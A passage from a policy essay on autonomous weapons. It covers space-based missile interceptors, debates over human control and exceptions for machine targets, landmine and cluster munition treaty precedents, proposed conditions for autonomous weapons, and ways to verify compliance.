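This requires many interceptors. Suppose each one can reach a rising missile up to 800 km away before the missile's engines stop. It then covers about 2 million of the Earth's 510 million square kilometers, so if the interceptors are spread evenly, only about one in 250 is close enough at any moment. Stopping ten missiles launched together from one area would take about 2,500 interceptors, even if none missed, and each extra missile would require 250 more. A real constellation could concentrate on certain latitudes and need somewhat fewer, but adding missiles would still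 be cheaper than adding the interceptors to stop them.

The Pentagon hasn't committed to orbital interceptors, mainly because of their cost. By May 2026, they were no longer an essential part of the Golden Dome program, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026). Twelve companies are competing to develop them, and in August all twelve were set to continue past the first of four stages. Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will decide on production only after the fourth stage. The first actual intercepts are scheduled for June 2029, a year after the shield is supposed to start working.

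Boost-phase defense would leave almost no time for human approval, because the interceptor needs most of the few minutes available to reach its target. Missiles may also be hard to recognize soon after liftoff, when a rocket carrying a satellite or astronauts may look much the same to anyone who doesn't know the launch schedule. An interceptor that can hit a missile in space may also be able to hit a satellite, as the SM-3 did. Governments use satellites to detect nuclear attacks and send orders to their forces, so they would have reason to worry about thousands of interceptors in orbit even if the United States never aimed one at a satellite.

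### Why do Russia and China call a shield a threat?

In May 2025, Russia and China called the US Golden Dome missile defense plan "deeply destabilizing" and alleged that the United States was acquiring a "first strike" capability (Liang, 2025, *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*). A year later they called it "a clear threat to strategic stability" (Wang, *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses 'clear threat' to stability*). They also criticized Washington for not working on a replacement for a landmark nuclear treaty (The Standard, 2026, *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans*).

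The argument that a missile shield can help a country attack depends on retaliation. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear warheads that can reach the United States, and a surprise US attack would destroy 90% of them. The remaining 30 would be enough to deter the attack. But if a US shield could stop 80% of them, only six would get through. The same shield would let 60 through if the country launched all 300 first. A shield can therefore be fairly poor protection against a full attack and still take away most of a rival's ability to retaliate.

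Governments plan for leaders they don't trust and for shields that work better than expected, so they can fear a US first strike even though no sensible president would accept six nuclear explosions in American cities. That fear may be exaggerated, but Russia and China can respond to it by building more warheads or by preparing to launch them sooner in a crisis. Either response would make Americans less safe.

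The United States replies that its rivals started this. In a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, Trump's order cites their new delivery systems and "their own homeland integrated air and missile defense capabilities". The order also makes it US policy to guarantee a second-strike capability alongside the shield, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Iron Dome for America*. The US complaint about double standards is reasonable, since Russia has long had a missile defense around Moscow. But guaranteeing that the United States can retaliate does not reassure Russia or China that they could retaliate too.

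Parts of the order also strengthen their case. The text in the Federal Register (2025) lists attacks by "peer" adversaries among those the shield should stop, whereas earlier US plans mostly aimed at small attacks from countries like North Korea. It calls for defenses against a "countervalue" attack, meaning one on cities and other things a society values, which is what a weaker nuclear power would threaten in retaliation. It also calls for ways to defeat missile attacks "prior to launch". The order doesn't specify whether this means bombing launchers, hacking them or something else, and it doesn't call for automatic strikes. Still, removing that clause would address part of the criticism, because attacking a missile on its launcher looks the same to the other side whether the US calls it defense or a first strike.

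## Do exceptions for machine targets weaken human control elsewhere?

Critics of exceptions for machine targets argue that if we let machines decide when to shoot at missiles, we will later accept less human control over attacks on people. This could be true even if every Phalanx gun worked perfectly and nobody ever turned one on a human target. To confirm it, we would need to show that human control over attacks on people had declined and that tolerance for automatic fire at objects had helped cause the decline.

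There are at least three ways this could happen:

- Practice can set the standard. Officers and engineers who work with automatic missile defenses may come to see a brief chance to veto as normal. When somebody proposes a weapon that attacks people, they may compare it with those defenses and not with a soldier aiming a rifle.
- Governments can stretch definitions. If "human control" includes a sailor who has six seconds to stop a gun from firing at a missile, it is harder to explain why it excludes a soldier who has six seconds to stop a drone from attacking a person.
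- Armed forces can buy and train around automation. A force with one supervisor for every ten automatic guns can't easily go back to approving each shot, whatever its rules say.

These problems need different remedies. Clearer wording would make a definition harder to stretch, but an army that never trained operators would still lack them.

### What Bode and Watts found

The most thorough research behind the claim is *Meaning-less Human Control*, by the political scientists Bode and Watts (2021). They cataloged 28 air defense systems that at least 60 states have operated: 11 short-range systems like the Phalanx, 11 longer-range ones like Patriot, and six built mainly to stop ballistic missiles. For each system, they looked for information on what it does automatically, how upgrades changed it, how fast it reacts and how many targets it can handle at once. They then studied the destruction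 of three airliners and Patriot's two attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003.

In automatic mode, several of the short-range systems reportedly fire about six seconds after detecting a target. Russia's S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate in that time. In the accidents, they found operators who didn't understand how the system classified aircraft, knew too little about what else was flying, or had too little training. The officer who decided to fire on the British Tornado was a 22-year-old lieutenant who had just finished training.

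Bode and Watts also found that a US statute has required an "affirmative human decision" since 1987 before missile defenses use lethal force, but that nobody has defined the phrase. They conclude that states have come to accept a minimal role for operators as appropriate without ever debating it, and that this unspoken norm undercuts efforts to write a stronger standard into a treaty.

Bode later argued in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (2023) that designing weapons, training people to use them and operating them have already shaped what states consider normal human control. The Asser Institute's *DILEMA Lecture by Dr Ingvild Bode* extends this argument to the UN talks, where diplomats have mostly ignored the norm from air defense and occasionally endorsed it. In Bode's view, both responses validate the norm without examining what it contains. In the European Research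 Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode worries that people take comfort from having a human "in the loop" who may not know enough about the situation to be useful.

The 2021 study relies on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, which may exaggerate how automatic a system is. Rules of engagement are usually secret, so the catalog may include automatic modes that crews rarely use. Bode and Watts acknowledge both problems and describe their entries as indicative.

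### Did control erode, or was it always weak?

When Bode and Watts call human control "meaningless", they mean that operators often have too little time and information to make a real decision, and that human control has come to mean less over the years. The first claim is well supported, at least for automatic modes, but the evidence for the second is much weaker.

The Soviet AK-630M entered service in 1979 and the Phalanx in 1980, and both can fire automatically. If a Phalanx operator had a few seconds to intervene in 1980 and has a few seconds now, control is weak but hasn't eroded. A single reaction time for each system can't show whether control has changed. Some upgrades reduce the crew's control and others increase it. New algorithms helped the Dutch Goalkeeper gun detect targets and switch between them faster, which leaves its crew less time. An upgrade to the French Crotale gave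 its crew an infrared camera to see whether a radar dot is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

The Patriot missile system is the strongest example of human control eroding, because the US Army came to rely on an automatic mode that it had first told crews to avoid. But commanders tightened control again after the 2003 accidents, and all of this happened within air defense, so it doesn't show that control weakened elsewhere.

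The airliner cases are less useful because people decided to fire. In 2020, an Iranian crew fired at a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran with 176 people aboard. Iranian investigators said the crew had moved its launcher without realigning the radar, and then fired without permission. This was a failure of human control, but it's hard to blame on a tolerance for automatic weapons.

More importantly, none of the 28 systems was built to attack people on the ground, so the study can't show that low standards spread from missiles to human targets. It does include one piece of evidence that they hadn't spread to Britain's policy on other weapons by 2014, 34 years after the Phalanx entered service. That year, a government peer told the House of Lords that in British operations a human assessed every target and authorized every release of weapons. The only exception the peer mentioned was that a few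 "defensive anti-materiel systems", such as the Phalanx, could find targets themselves.

The same answer may also stretch the meaning of "authorize" slightly. According to the answer, a human had to authorize the release of weapons even for these systems. When a gun is in automatic mode, that is true only if switching it on counts as authorizing everything the gun then shoots at.

Campaigners have also used the term loosely. Bode and Watts quote a 2020 document in which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said that the Phalanx and Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control" because they work within tight limits, target munitions and can be overridden. Bode and Watts object that this overlooks how little an operator can do in practice.

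I think this objection is right, but it supports having an explicit exception. If a treaty requires meaningful human control over every weapon, and governments insist on keeping the Phalanx, a gun that shoots at missiles, they will have to interpret "meaningful" loosely enough to allow it. An army can then apply the same loose interpretation to a drone that hunts people. If the treaty exempts guns that shoot at missiles, the standard for everything else can stay strict. The text that the UN group agreed in September 2026 has no such exception, so its phrase about control and human judgment has to fit both kinds of weapon.

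Bode and Watts prefer to write three conditions into international law: operators must understand how the system picks targets, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choices. A Phalanx crew facing several fast missiles might be unable to do the last. Governments would then have to stop using automatic mode, weaken the conditions, or add an exception after all.

### Would a ban on targeting people be possible without an exception?

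Some supporters of a ban have long been willing to exempt missile defense. In *Stopping Killer Robots*, Sauer thinks it might be reasonable to exempt automatic defenses whose only purpose is to protect human life by targeting incoming munitions. Asaro, a prominent campaigner, says in the Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020) that the movement isn't really trying to ban anti-missile systems. According to the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017), an open letter that more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed in 2015 covered only "offensive" weapons beyond meaningful human control.

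These exemptions are narrower than most exceptions for machine targets. Sauer's exemption would cover a gun that shoots down shells but not a munition that searches for tanks.

Paul Scharre makes the political case for a broader compromise. In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024), he calls attempts to ban autonomous weapons entirely "likely futile" because their military value is too great. He proposes that governments could instead ban those that target people. He considers these more dangerous than weapons that target only vehicles or equipment, and thinks the harm they could do far exceeds their military value. He also told the Future of Life Institute that supervised automatic defenses are "really needed" against threats too fast for people. If so, countries that have these defenses would probably reject a treaty that banned them, though Scharre doesn't specifically say that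 states would refuse to give up missile defense.

His historical research gives this argument some support. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that narrower agreements may work. In the version published by CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, they conclude that states' willingness to give up a weapon depends most on its military value. The ban on blinding lasers succeeded partly because it was narrow and still let armies dazzle an enemy temporarily.

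But the same research gives reason to doubt rules that permit a weapon against some targets and ban it against others. In the early 20th century, governments tried to limit which targets submarines and bombers could attack. They showed some restraint at first, but in wartime they came to attack the prohibited targets too. CNAS finds that complete bans on a weapon have generally worked better than rules about when to use it.

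A ban on targeting people resembles the successful bans if weapons built to attack machines can't also attack people. For example, a government can keep a gun whose sensors and software can only recognize missiles, and ban other guns. But if the same drone can attack either tanks or people depending on a menu setting, the ban only restricts how the drone is used, much like the failed rules for submarines.

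### Anti-vehicle mines

The 1997 landmine treaty is the closest precedent for treating people and machines differently. It bans mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", and the ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons uses very similar wording. The treaty doesn't cover mines that need a vehicle to set them off, even if they carry a device that explodes when somebody tampers with them.

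The negotiators worked to keep this exception narrow. An earlier CCW protocol had defined anti-personnel mines as those "primarily" designed to be set off by a person, so mines with two purposes could fall outside the definition. The 1997 treaty dropped the word. The United States wanted to keep anti-personnel mines that it packed together with anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from clearing the anti-tank mines. The other governments refused, and the United States did not join the treaty.

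CNAS points out that the treaty looks like a simple ban but has complicated compromises in its definitions. One of these, the exception for anti-vehicle mines, has caused a long argument because some of these mines have tripwires or fuses so sensitive that a person can set them off. Campaigners and the ICRC say such a mine is an anti-personnel mine whatever its maker calls it, but some governments have disagreed. The limits of the exception have therefore been unclear, but governments haven't used it to bring back ordinary anti-personnel mines.

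Anti-vehicle mines have still killed people. The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining and its research partners counted several hundred casualties a year from these mines in the second half of the 2010s, many of them civilians. A bus or an ambulance can set off a mine meant for a tank. In April 2017, an armored car carrying international monitors hit a mine on a road in eastern Ukraine, and the explosion killed Joseph Stone, an American paramedic. Investigators concluded that it was very probably an anti-vehicle mine and that nobody had aimed it at the monitors.

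The exempt mines also stayed under weaker rules. In 2006, governments at the CCW failed to agree on proposals to make anti-vehicle mines easier to detect and to limit how long they stay active. Banning the worst weapon may reduce the pressure to restrict the one left out. That is a harm of the exception, but it is different from erosion, because the victims were hit by weapons the treaty had always allowed.

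Against this, more than 160 states joined the treaty, and probably far fewer would have joined if it had also banned anti-vehicle mines. Landmine Monitor, a yearly report by the campaign behind the treaty, recorded about 25 casualties a day from mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013. The treaty doesn't account for the whole decline, since some wars also ended and clearance teams removed old mines. Casualties rose again to about 17 a day in 2024, largely because of newer wars and homemade mines.

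### Cluster munitions that look for one target

The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small explosives over an area, has an exception even closer to the subject of autonomous weapons. Under Article 2(2)(c), a munition is not a cluster munition if it meets all five of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
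- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it if it fails to explode.

The German SMArt 155 artillery shell qualifies. It releases two submunitions that descend by parachute, scan the ground for an armored vehicle and fire at it. No person approves the individual vehicle, which may well have a crew inside. The negotiators accepted this because the shell avoids the two problems they were trying to solve, which were explosions over a wide area and duds that kill people later.

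The CBU-105, the US weapon that Work cites to defend attacks on groups of vehicles, also has submunitions that search for vehicles and are supposed to destroy or disable themselves. But it carries 40, which is over the treaty's limit, so members are banned from using it. The limit turned out to be sensible. After the Saudi-led coalition used CBU-105s in Yemen in 2015, Human Rights Watch found unexploded submunitions and reported civilian injuries. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the United States had joined the treaty. If the treaty had exempted every weapon that looks for a single target object, the CBU-105 might have qualified.

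This exception seems to have stayed narrow. Members haven't widened it, and few weapons qualify. Ukraine has used the SMArt 155 and a similar shell, the Bonus, against Russia. There appears to be no well-documented case of either one killing civilians, but casualty reports on cluster munitions don't count exempt weapons, so some cases could be missing. The same campaigners' yearly report recorded 314 casualties from banned cluster munitions in 2024, most of them in Ukraine.

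Both treaties are therefore evidence that an exception for objects doesn't inevitably undermine the ban on weapons that harm people. They are imperfect precedents, though, because a software update might change which targets a drone recognizes but can't turn an anti-tank mine into an anti-personnel mine. Inspectors can also count submunitions, but they have no similar way to check which targets a drone's software might recognize later.

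### The withdrawals of 2025

In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, and Ukraine said it was suspending its obligations. These countries could already lay as many anti-vehicle mines as they liked. They wanted anti-personnel mines to defend themselves against Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used such mines widely in Ukraine. Because they objected to the ban itself, their decisions don't show that the compromise of banning anti-personnel mines while allowing anti-vehicle mines had collapsed. Lithuania's departure from the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025 was similar, since it wanted weapons that treaty banned.

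The withdrawals do weaken the argument for exceptions in another way. Letting states keep anti-vehicle mines helped to attract members, but it didn't stop those that felt threatened from leaving. CNAS argues that armies hold back in wartime mostly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind, which does little good if the enemy already uses the weapon. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons could lose members in the same way if Russia stayed outside it, even with a generous exception for missile defense.

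### What would count as evidence of erosion?

A good test would compare countries. Suppose that in two countries a person must approve every attack on a human target, and does. One country then makes an exception for machine targets and the other doesn't. Ten years later, a person approves 70% of attacks on human targets in the country with the exception and 75% in the other. Control has declined in both, but the exception might explain only about 5 of the 30 percentage points lost in the country that made it. Looking at that country alone would make the exception seem far more harmful than it was.

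Nobody can run this test today, because armed forces don't publish the figures. The next best evidence might be documents such as a legal review that cites the Phalanx to justify a weapon that targets people. The closest public example may be Canning's 2006 slides, which cited the Phalanx and Patriot as precedents and also listed killing the source of incoming fire as a defense. Critics fear this kind of reasoning, but the slides were one engineer's proposal.

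Rules for machine targets loosened in 2025 and 2026, particularly for counter-drone weapons in the United States, but this expanded the exception within the category of machine targets. At the UN talks, the US objection to the term "human control" and Turkey's statement about self-protection both point toward a looser standard. Turkey's case fits the worry about stretched definitions fairly well, because Turkey used self-defense to support a general reading of control. Neither country is known to have used missile defense to justify letting machines target people.

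The battlefield evidence is harder to interpret. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* says that autonomous weapons cause casualties every day in the war between Russia and Ukraine. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* says more cautiously that loitering munitions, which circle while they look for a target, usually operate with human approval but appear able to use force without it. The two accounts may define autonomy differently.

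Even if people are losing control over attacks on soldiers in Ukraine, missile defense is probably not the main reason. Scharre's explanation is simpler. Jammers cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and each side hunts the other's pilots, so a drone that needs neither a link nor a pilot is very valuable. He also expects competition for speed to expand the role of machines over the coming decades. These pressures would give armies strong reasons to automate attacks on people even if automatic defenses like the Phalanx had never been built. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre calls automatic air defense a "very narrow domain" and says that forces haven't used the automatic modes widely in conflicts.

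## Which conditions could replace the label "machines only"?

Under the cluster munitions treaty, a weapon that targets vehicles is exempt only if it meets five specific conditions. Governments could write rules for autonomous weapons in the same way. Seven conditions could achieve some of what people expect from the label "machines only", though none is enough alone.

### What each condition adds

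The condition closest to "machines only" is that nobody is aboard the target. It would protect tank crews and pilots, whom the term "materiel target" doesn't protect. But sensors usually can't detect whether anyone is inside a machine, and some helicopters can fly with or without a pilot. A workable rule would probably have to name targets that can't carry a person, such as missiles and small drones. That rule still wouldn't protect people below from falling debris.

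Requiring targets to be military by nature mainly prevents mistaken identity. In its position paper, the ICRC gives the example of a weapon that reacts to the sonar signature, shape or course of an enemy submarine and is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. A weapon that targets utility trucks used by soldiers, by contrast, could easily attack civilians fleeing in similar trucks. The condition rules out targeting the trucks but allows targeting the submarine, even though it has a crew.

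A rule could also require that an attack is already under way, so that the weapon fires by itself only when waiting is dangerous. This would stop it from firing by itself at parked launchers or at drones that are only taking photographs. But somebody has to define an attack in terms that software can measure, such as speed and course. In 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that fitted the computer's definition of an attacking missile.

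Limits on place, time and the number of engagements are useful whatever the target. Suppose 20 harmless aircraft pass an automatic turret every hour, and it wrongly fires at one in 1,000. If the crew leaves it in automatic mode all day, it will make a mistake about every two days. If they switch it on only for a 30-minute raid, the expected number of mistakes is 0.01. A cap on engagements helps when errors repeat. After a faulty update, a turret might fire at every friendly drone it detects, but a cap of five engagements would stop it until a person intervened.

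The December 2025 treaty draft from the GGE on LAWS suggests all of these limits, as well as limits on types of target. Under the draft, states should also ensure that a system can't significantly change its own mission parameters, for example by learning during a mission. Otherwise the software could loosen the limits people had set.

To stop a wrong attack, a person has to notice the mistake, decide to intervene and send a command before the weapon fires. If this takes eight seconds and a gun fires six seconds after detecting a target, the operator can't prevent the first wrong attack but may prevent a second. In April 2026 ARI, a US policy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive this, and it wouldn't apply to time-critical defensive systems. That exclusion depends on urgency, which seems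 like a better test than whether the target is a machine. But five seconds won't help operators who have no independent information, and the crew that shot down the Tornado made their mistake despite having about a minute.

For cyber defense, the most useful condition is that effects stay on the defender's own network. Guns have no exact equivalent, because bullets can't be recalled once they leave the base.

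Finally, changing the target list can undo most of these conditions, so a rule could require a new review after every change. Existing texts only partly require this. The Department of Defense requires a new senior review if the intended targets of a previously approved weapon change substantially. But a weapon that was exempt from senior review stays exempt if its new targets also fit the exemption. A supervised ship's gun could therefore go from attacking missiles to attacking crewed speedboats without a senior review. Under Gillibrand's bill, the defense secretary would report substantial changes in a certification due before fielding. It isn't clear whether updating a weapon already in service counts as fielding it again.

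A target list can also become wrong if nobody updates it. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) discuss a Tomahawk missile that destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026. Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. Citing a Military Times investigation, they write that the likely cause was old data that still classified the site as a military compound, although it had been a school for more than a decade. The missile didn't choose its own target, but an autonomous weapon with an outdated list could make the same mistake. Approvals should therefore expire even if the list hasn't changed.

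### Five cases

Five cases show how the conditions work together:

- A ship's gun in automatic mode shoots at a missile over open sea.
- A supervised automatic turret shoots at drones over a city.
- A loitering weapon without a video link searches for a military radar on a truck.
- An interceptor drone, which its owner approved for use against other drones, meets a crewed military helicopter and attacks it by itself.
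- A cyber agent, which its owner approved for defending a network, disables a rented server abroad that an intruder is using.

| Condition | Ship's gun | City turret | Loitering weapon | Interceptor drone | Cyber agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No people aboard | Yes | Yes | Usually not | No | Yes |
| Military by nature | Yes | Depends on the drone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attack under way | Yes | Depends on the drone | Not necessarily | Depends on the helicopter | Yes |
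| Limits on place, time and number | Easy to set | Easy to set, but civilians are below | Possible, but the search area may be large | Possible | Hard to set, because damage can spread |
| A person can stop it in time | Often not the first shot | Sometimes | No | Only with a working link | Rarely |
| Effects stay on own network | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant | No |
| Target is on the reviewed list | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

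The ship's gun meets the conditions best, although its crew may be unable to stop the first shot. The cyber agent meets the condition that nobody is aboard and responds to a real attack, but it could shut down a clinic that shares the server. The radar truck and the helicopter are military by nature but have people in them. How well the turret meets the conditions depends largely on whether the drone is a Shahed heading for an apartment block or a hobbyist's quadcopter.

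The next table applies three existing texts to the same cases. The Pentagon directive determines which weapons need senior review, Gillibrand's bill would determine which weapons the Pentagon may have, and the ICRC's proposal would determine what is legal for states that join a treaty.

| Case | Pentagon directive (2023) | Gillibrand's bill | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun against a missile | No senior review | Allowed with certification and senior approval | Allowed if no civilians are present |
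| City turret against drones | Unclear: a city may not be an "installation" | Unclear for the same reason | Not allowed, because civilians are present |
| Loitering weapon against a radar truck | Senior review | Needs approval by Congress | Allowed within strict limits, away from civilians |
| Interceptor drone against a crewed helicopter | Unclear: may not be local defense against an attack | Unclear for the same reason | Probably allowed within strict limits, away from civilians |
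| Cyber agent against a server abroad | Not covered | Senior approval, but unclear whether the weapons ban also applies | Unclear whether this is a weapon; if so, not allowed |

None of the three texts requires the target to be empty, so a crew alone wouldn't rule out the attack on the helicopter. Under both US texts, the result depends on whether an interceptor that has flown 20 km from its base is still providing local defense, and whether the helicopter is part of an attack. Unless both are true, the weapon would need senior review under the directive and approval by Congress under the bill.

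The ICRC's proposal is looser on the radar truck than the US texts, because it doesn't require an attack to be under way, but it is much stricter on the city turret. Both US texts make an exception for supervised defense of "installations with personnel", which covers a base inside a city but probably not the surrounding apartment blocks. The ICRC's position paper would keep autonomous weapons out of places with civilians altogether. But the two paragraphs the ICRC asked states to add to the UN text in August 2026 don't include this condition. With only those additions, a turret could still attack a Shahed over a city, but not a shop-bought quadcopter carrying a grenade.

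The position paper seems too strict here if holding fire lets a large drone hit an apartment block, especially in a raid too big for a person to approve each shot.

The cyber agent is the hardest case to classify. Gillibrand's bill doesn't define "weapon system". If the agent is one, the bill's general ban on autonomous weapons could apply as well as the requirement for senior approval, unless the clause on defending Pentagon networks exempts it. The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as systems that apply force to a target, and people disagree about whether switching off a server is force. If it is, the attack would be illegal under the proposal, because a rented server isn't military by nature.

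### What can outsiders check?

Inspectors can sometimes distinguish weapons that look the same. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Russian missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could recognize it by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. Fujimoto and Benz note that AI has no comparable physical signature. Researchers are studying what happens inside neural networks, but their methods don't yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept.

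An inspector can't tell by looking at an armed drone whether it will wait for an operator or which targets its software recognizes. Kallenborn (2025) notes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that autonomy may be only a setting on a remotely operated weapon. Armed forces are unlikely to let foreigners read their code. Even if they allowed it, they could install a different version after the inspectors left, as Altmann (2024) explains in *Verification Is Possible*. *Working Paper #2* (2018) by ICRAC, a group of academics who campaign for robot arms control, called it virtually impossible to verify that software has no autonomous option.

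Testing can estimate how often a weapon makes mistakes, but showing that mistakes are rare takes many trials. If a turret passes 300 harmless aircraft in tests without firing at any of them, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a mistake. Even then, the result would apply only to conditions like those tested. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do worse on images of Russia or Germany.

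Engagement logs show what happened afterward. Altmann's proposal, which he developed with the physicist Mark Gubrud, is for remotely controlled weapons:

1. The control station records what the operator saw and did, and the weapon separately records when it fired.
2. A computer turns each recording into a hash code, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the recording. Nobody can reconstruct the video from the code.
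3. An international organization collects the codes while the armed forces keep the recordings.
4. Months later, the organization asks for the recordings of some attacks, chosen at random or because they look suspicious, and checks them against the codes.

The control station also sends its code to the weapon right after an attack, which proves that the link was working. The scheme can show that nobody altered a recording after its code was stored, but not that the operator thought carefully before pressing the button or that the army recorded every attack. Altmann says that possible methods of cheating need more research.

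The scheme doesn't directly fit an automatic ship's gun, because no one gives a command for each shot, and Altmann leaves such guns for further study. A navy could instead log the software version, the target list, the moment the crew switched to automatic mode, and the radar track behind each shot. It would also need to add a long random number to the file before computing the hash code. Otherwise, if the list contains 20 kinds of target that can each be on or off, there are only about a million possible lists, and an enemy who obtained the code could try them all.

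Investigators can also learn something without the owner's help. Kallenborn suggests looking for drones that react faster than people could, or for more drones than operators could plausibly control. If a wrecked drone has no way to receive commands, it probably chose its targets itself or followed a preset route. Kallenborn also treats the lack of a special AI chip as strong evidence that a drone isn't autonomous, but this seems overstated, since the Harpy uses much older technology to find radars. Armies can also hinder investigators by encrypting their drones' data or making the drones destroy themselves.

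Hardware limits are easier to inspect than software. Suppose a steel stop prevents a turret's barrel from pointing less than 10 degrees above the horizon. The turret then can't aim at people in the street beside it, whatever its software identifies as a target. But it also can't hit a drone 500 meters away that is flying lower than about 90 meters, and its bullets could still hit someone when they fall.

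Limits built into chips could be more flexible. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) discusses programmable devices that would stop AI chips from performing functions an agreement prohibits. This research is mainly about large data centers, though. A weapon's owner has physical access to the chip and could replace it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the strictest auditing experts have described, which includes short-notice inspections and destructive tests of sample hardware, isn't yet feasible even for AI companies.

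Certification means an official or independent assessor confirms that a weapon has met a standard. It can show that one version passed particular tests on a given date, so it has to be repeated after updates. ARI wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, along with a document listing the system's training data, known failures and appropriate uses.

Buyers can demand similar evidence from foreign suppliers. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) proposes that African governments make sellers declare their weapons' autonomous functions and targeting limits, provide test results, and accept checks on delivery and after every update. The buyer could suspend the contract if a claim proved false. Regional assessors would share the cost of the checks. This looks practical because a buyer has a reason to want the truth and can withhold money. Buyers have less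 leverage when there are few suppliers, and none over a country that builds its own weapons.

Incident reports reveal failures that nobody anticipated, but only if someone notices the failures and has to report them. The GGE on LAWS draft requires "internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting possible violations, so outsiders might never hear about the violations. Gillibrand's bill would make AI contractors report stolen models, security flaws and worrying model behavior. It doesn't clearly require anyone to tell Congress if an automatic gun with ordinary software shoots down a friendly aircraft. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the reports unless the armed forces also reveal how often they used the weapon.

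The history of arms control suggests that governments may settle for weak checks or leave strong ones unused. Wan and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a "challenge inspection" when they suspect cheating, but nobody has ever carried one out, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspections of military factories could be ready in two to four years, but that secrecy and a lack of political will would be major obstacles.

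### What if the enemy ignores the conditions?

Military critics object that every condition slows a force down or limits its options, while an enemy may accept none of them. The problem is clearest when jamming cuts the link to an operator, because a weapon that needs permission for each attack becomes useless. ARI accepts that this is the strongest military argument for autonomy. An enemy could also exploit a limit on engagements, for example by sending six drones at a turret it knows will stop after five.

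ARI replies that autonomy is also most dangerous when the link is lost, because nobody can call off a mistake. This is true, but it doesn't help a unit that needs the weapon. A better reply is that many conditions don't require a link. Commanders can set the area, duration and target list before launch, and the ICRC would accept a weapon that destroys or disables itself where supervision isn't feasible. A crew could also raise the turret's cap before a large raid, as long as a person makes that decision.

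Reviews and tests take months, which matters when an enemy changes its drones every few weeks. The ICRC (2026) argues that clear rules would save developers from expensive redesigns and let countries share standards. This is plausible for features such as logs and emergency stops, which are cheaper to build in at the start than to add later. It is less convincing for software that has to change constantly, because armies may be able to do no more than a quick review of each update.

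The worry about adversaries is well founded. China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes Horowitz's warning that UN negotiations could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". The ICRC itself acknowledges that military powers have been reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their potential enemies do.

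The paper argues that the most successful bans came before armies had used the weapon, as with certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995. This supports acting early against anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The argument applies less to weapons that target machines, since armies have relied on some of those for decades.

Wan and colleagues recommend that willing states negotiate without the major powers, as they did for the cluster munitions treaty. Those negotiations had a shared goal, a two-year deadline and voting instead of consensus, and 111 states signed the treaty. They say that because of the treaty, using cluster munitions now damages a country's reputation. But Russia and Ukraine have both used them anyway, so a country facing invasion can't count on concern for reputation to restrain its enemy.

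How much it matters if an enemy ignores a condition depends on the condition. An army that tests its guns, limits when they fire and trains people to stop them protects its own pilots and civilians, even if the enemy does none of this. The Patriot crews in 2003 would have benefited from better safeguards whatever Iraq did. By contrast, a rule against automatic attacks on crewed machines gives an advantage to an enemy who ignores it. That advantage is limited because an operator could still approve an attack on a helicopter or a tank. It would be greatest when jamming was heavy or many crewed vehicles attacked at once.

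Governments could also try some of the checks before they agree on any limits. Altmann suggests that states could use secure attack records to build confidence, with a trusted intermediary holding the records' hash codes. If an automatic gun shot down a neighbor's aircraft by mistake, the state that owned the gun could release the recording and use the hash code to show that nobody had edited it since the attack.
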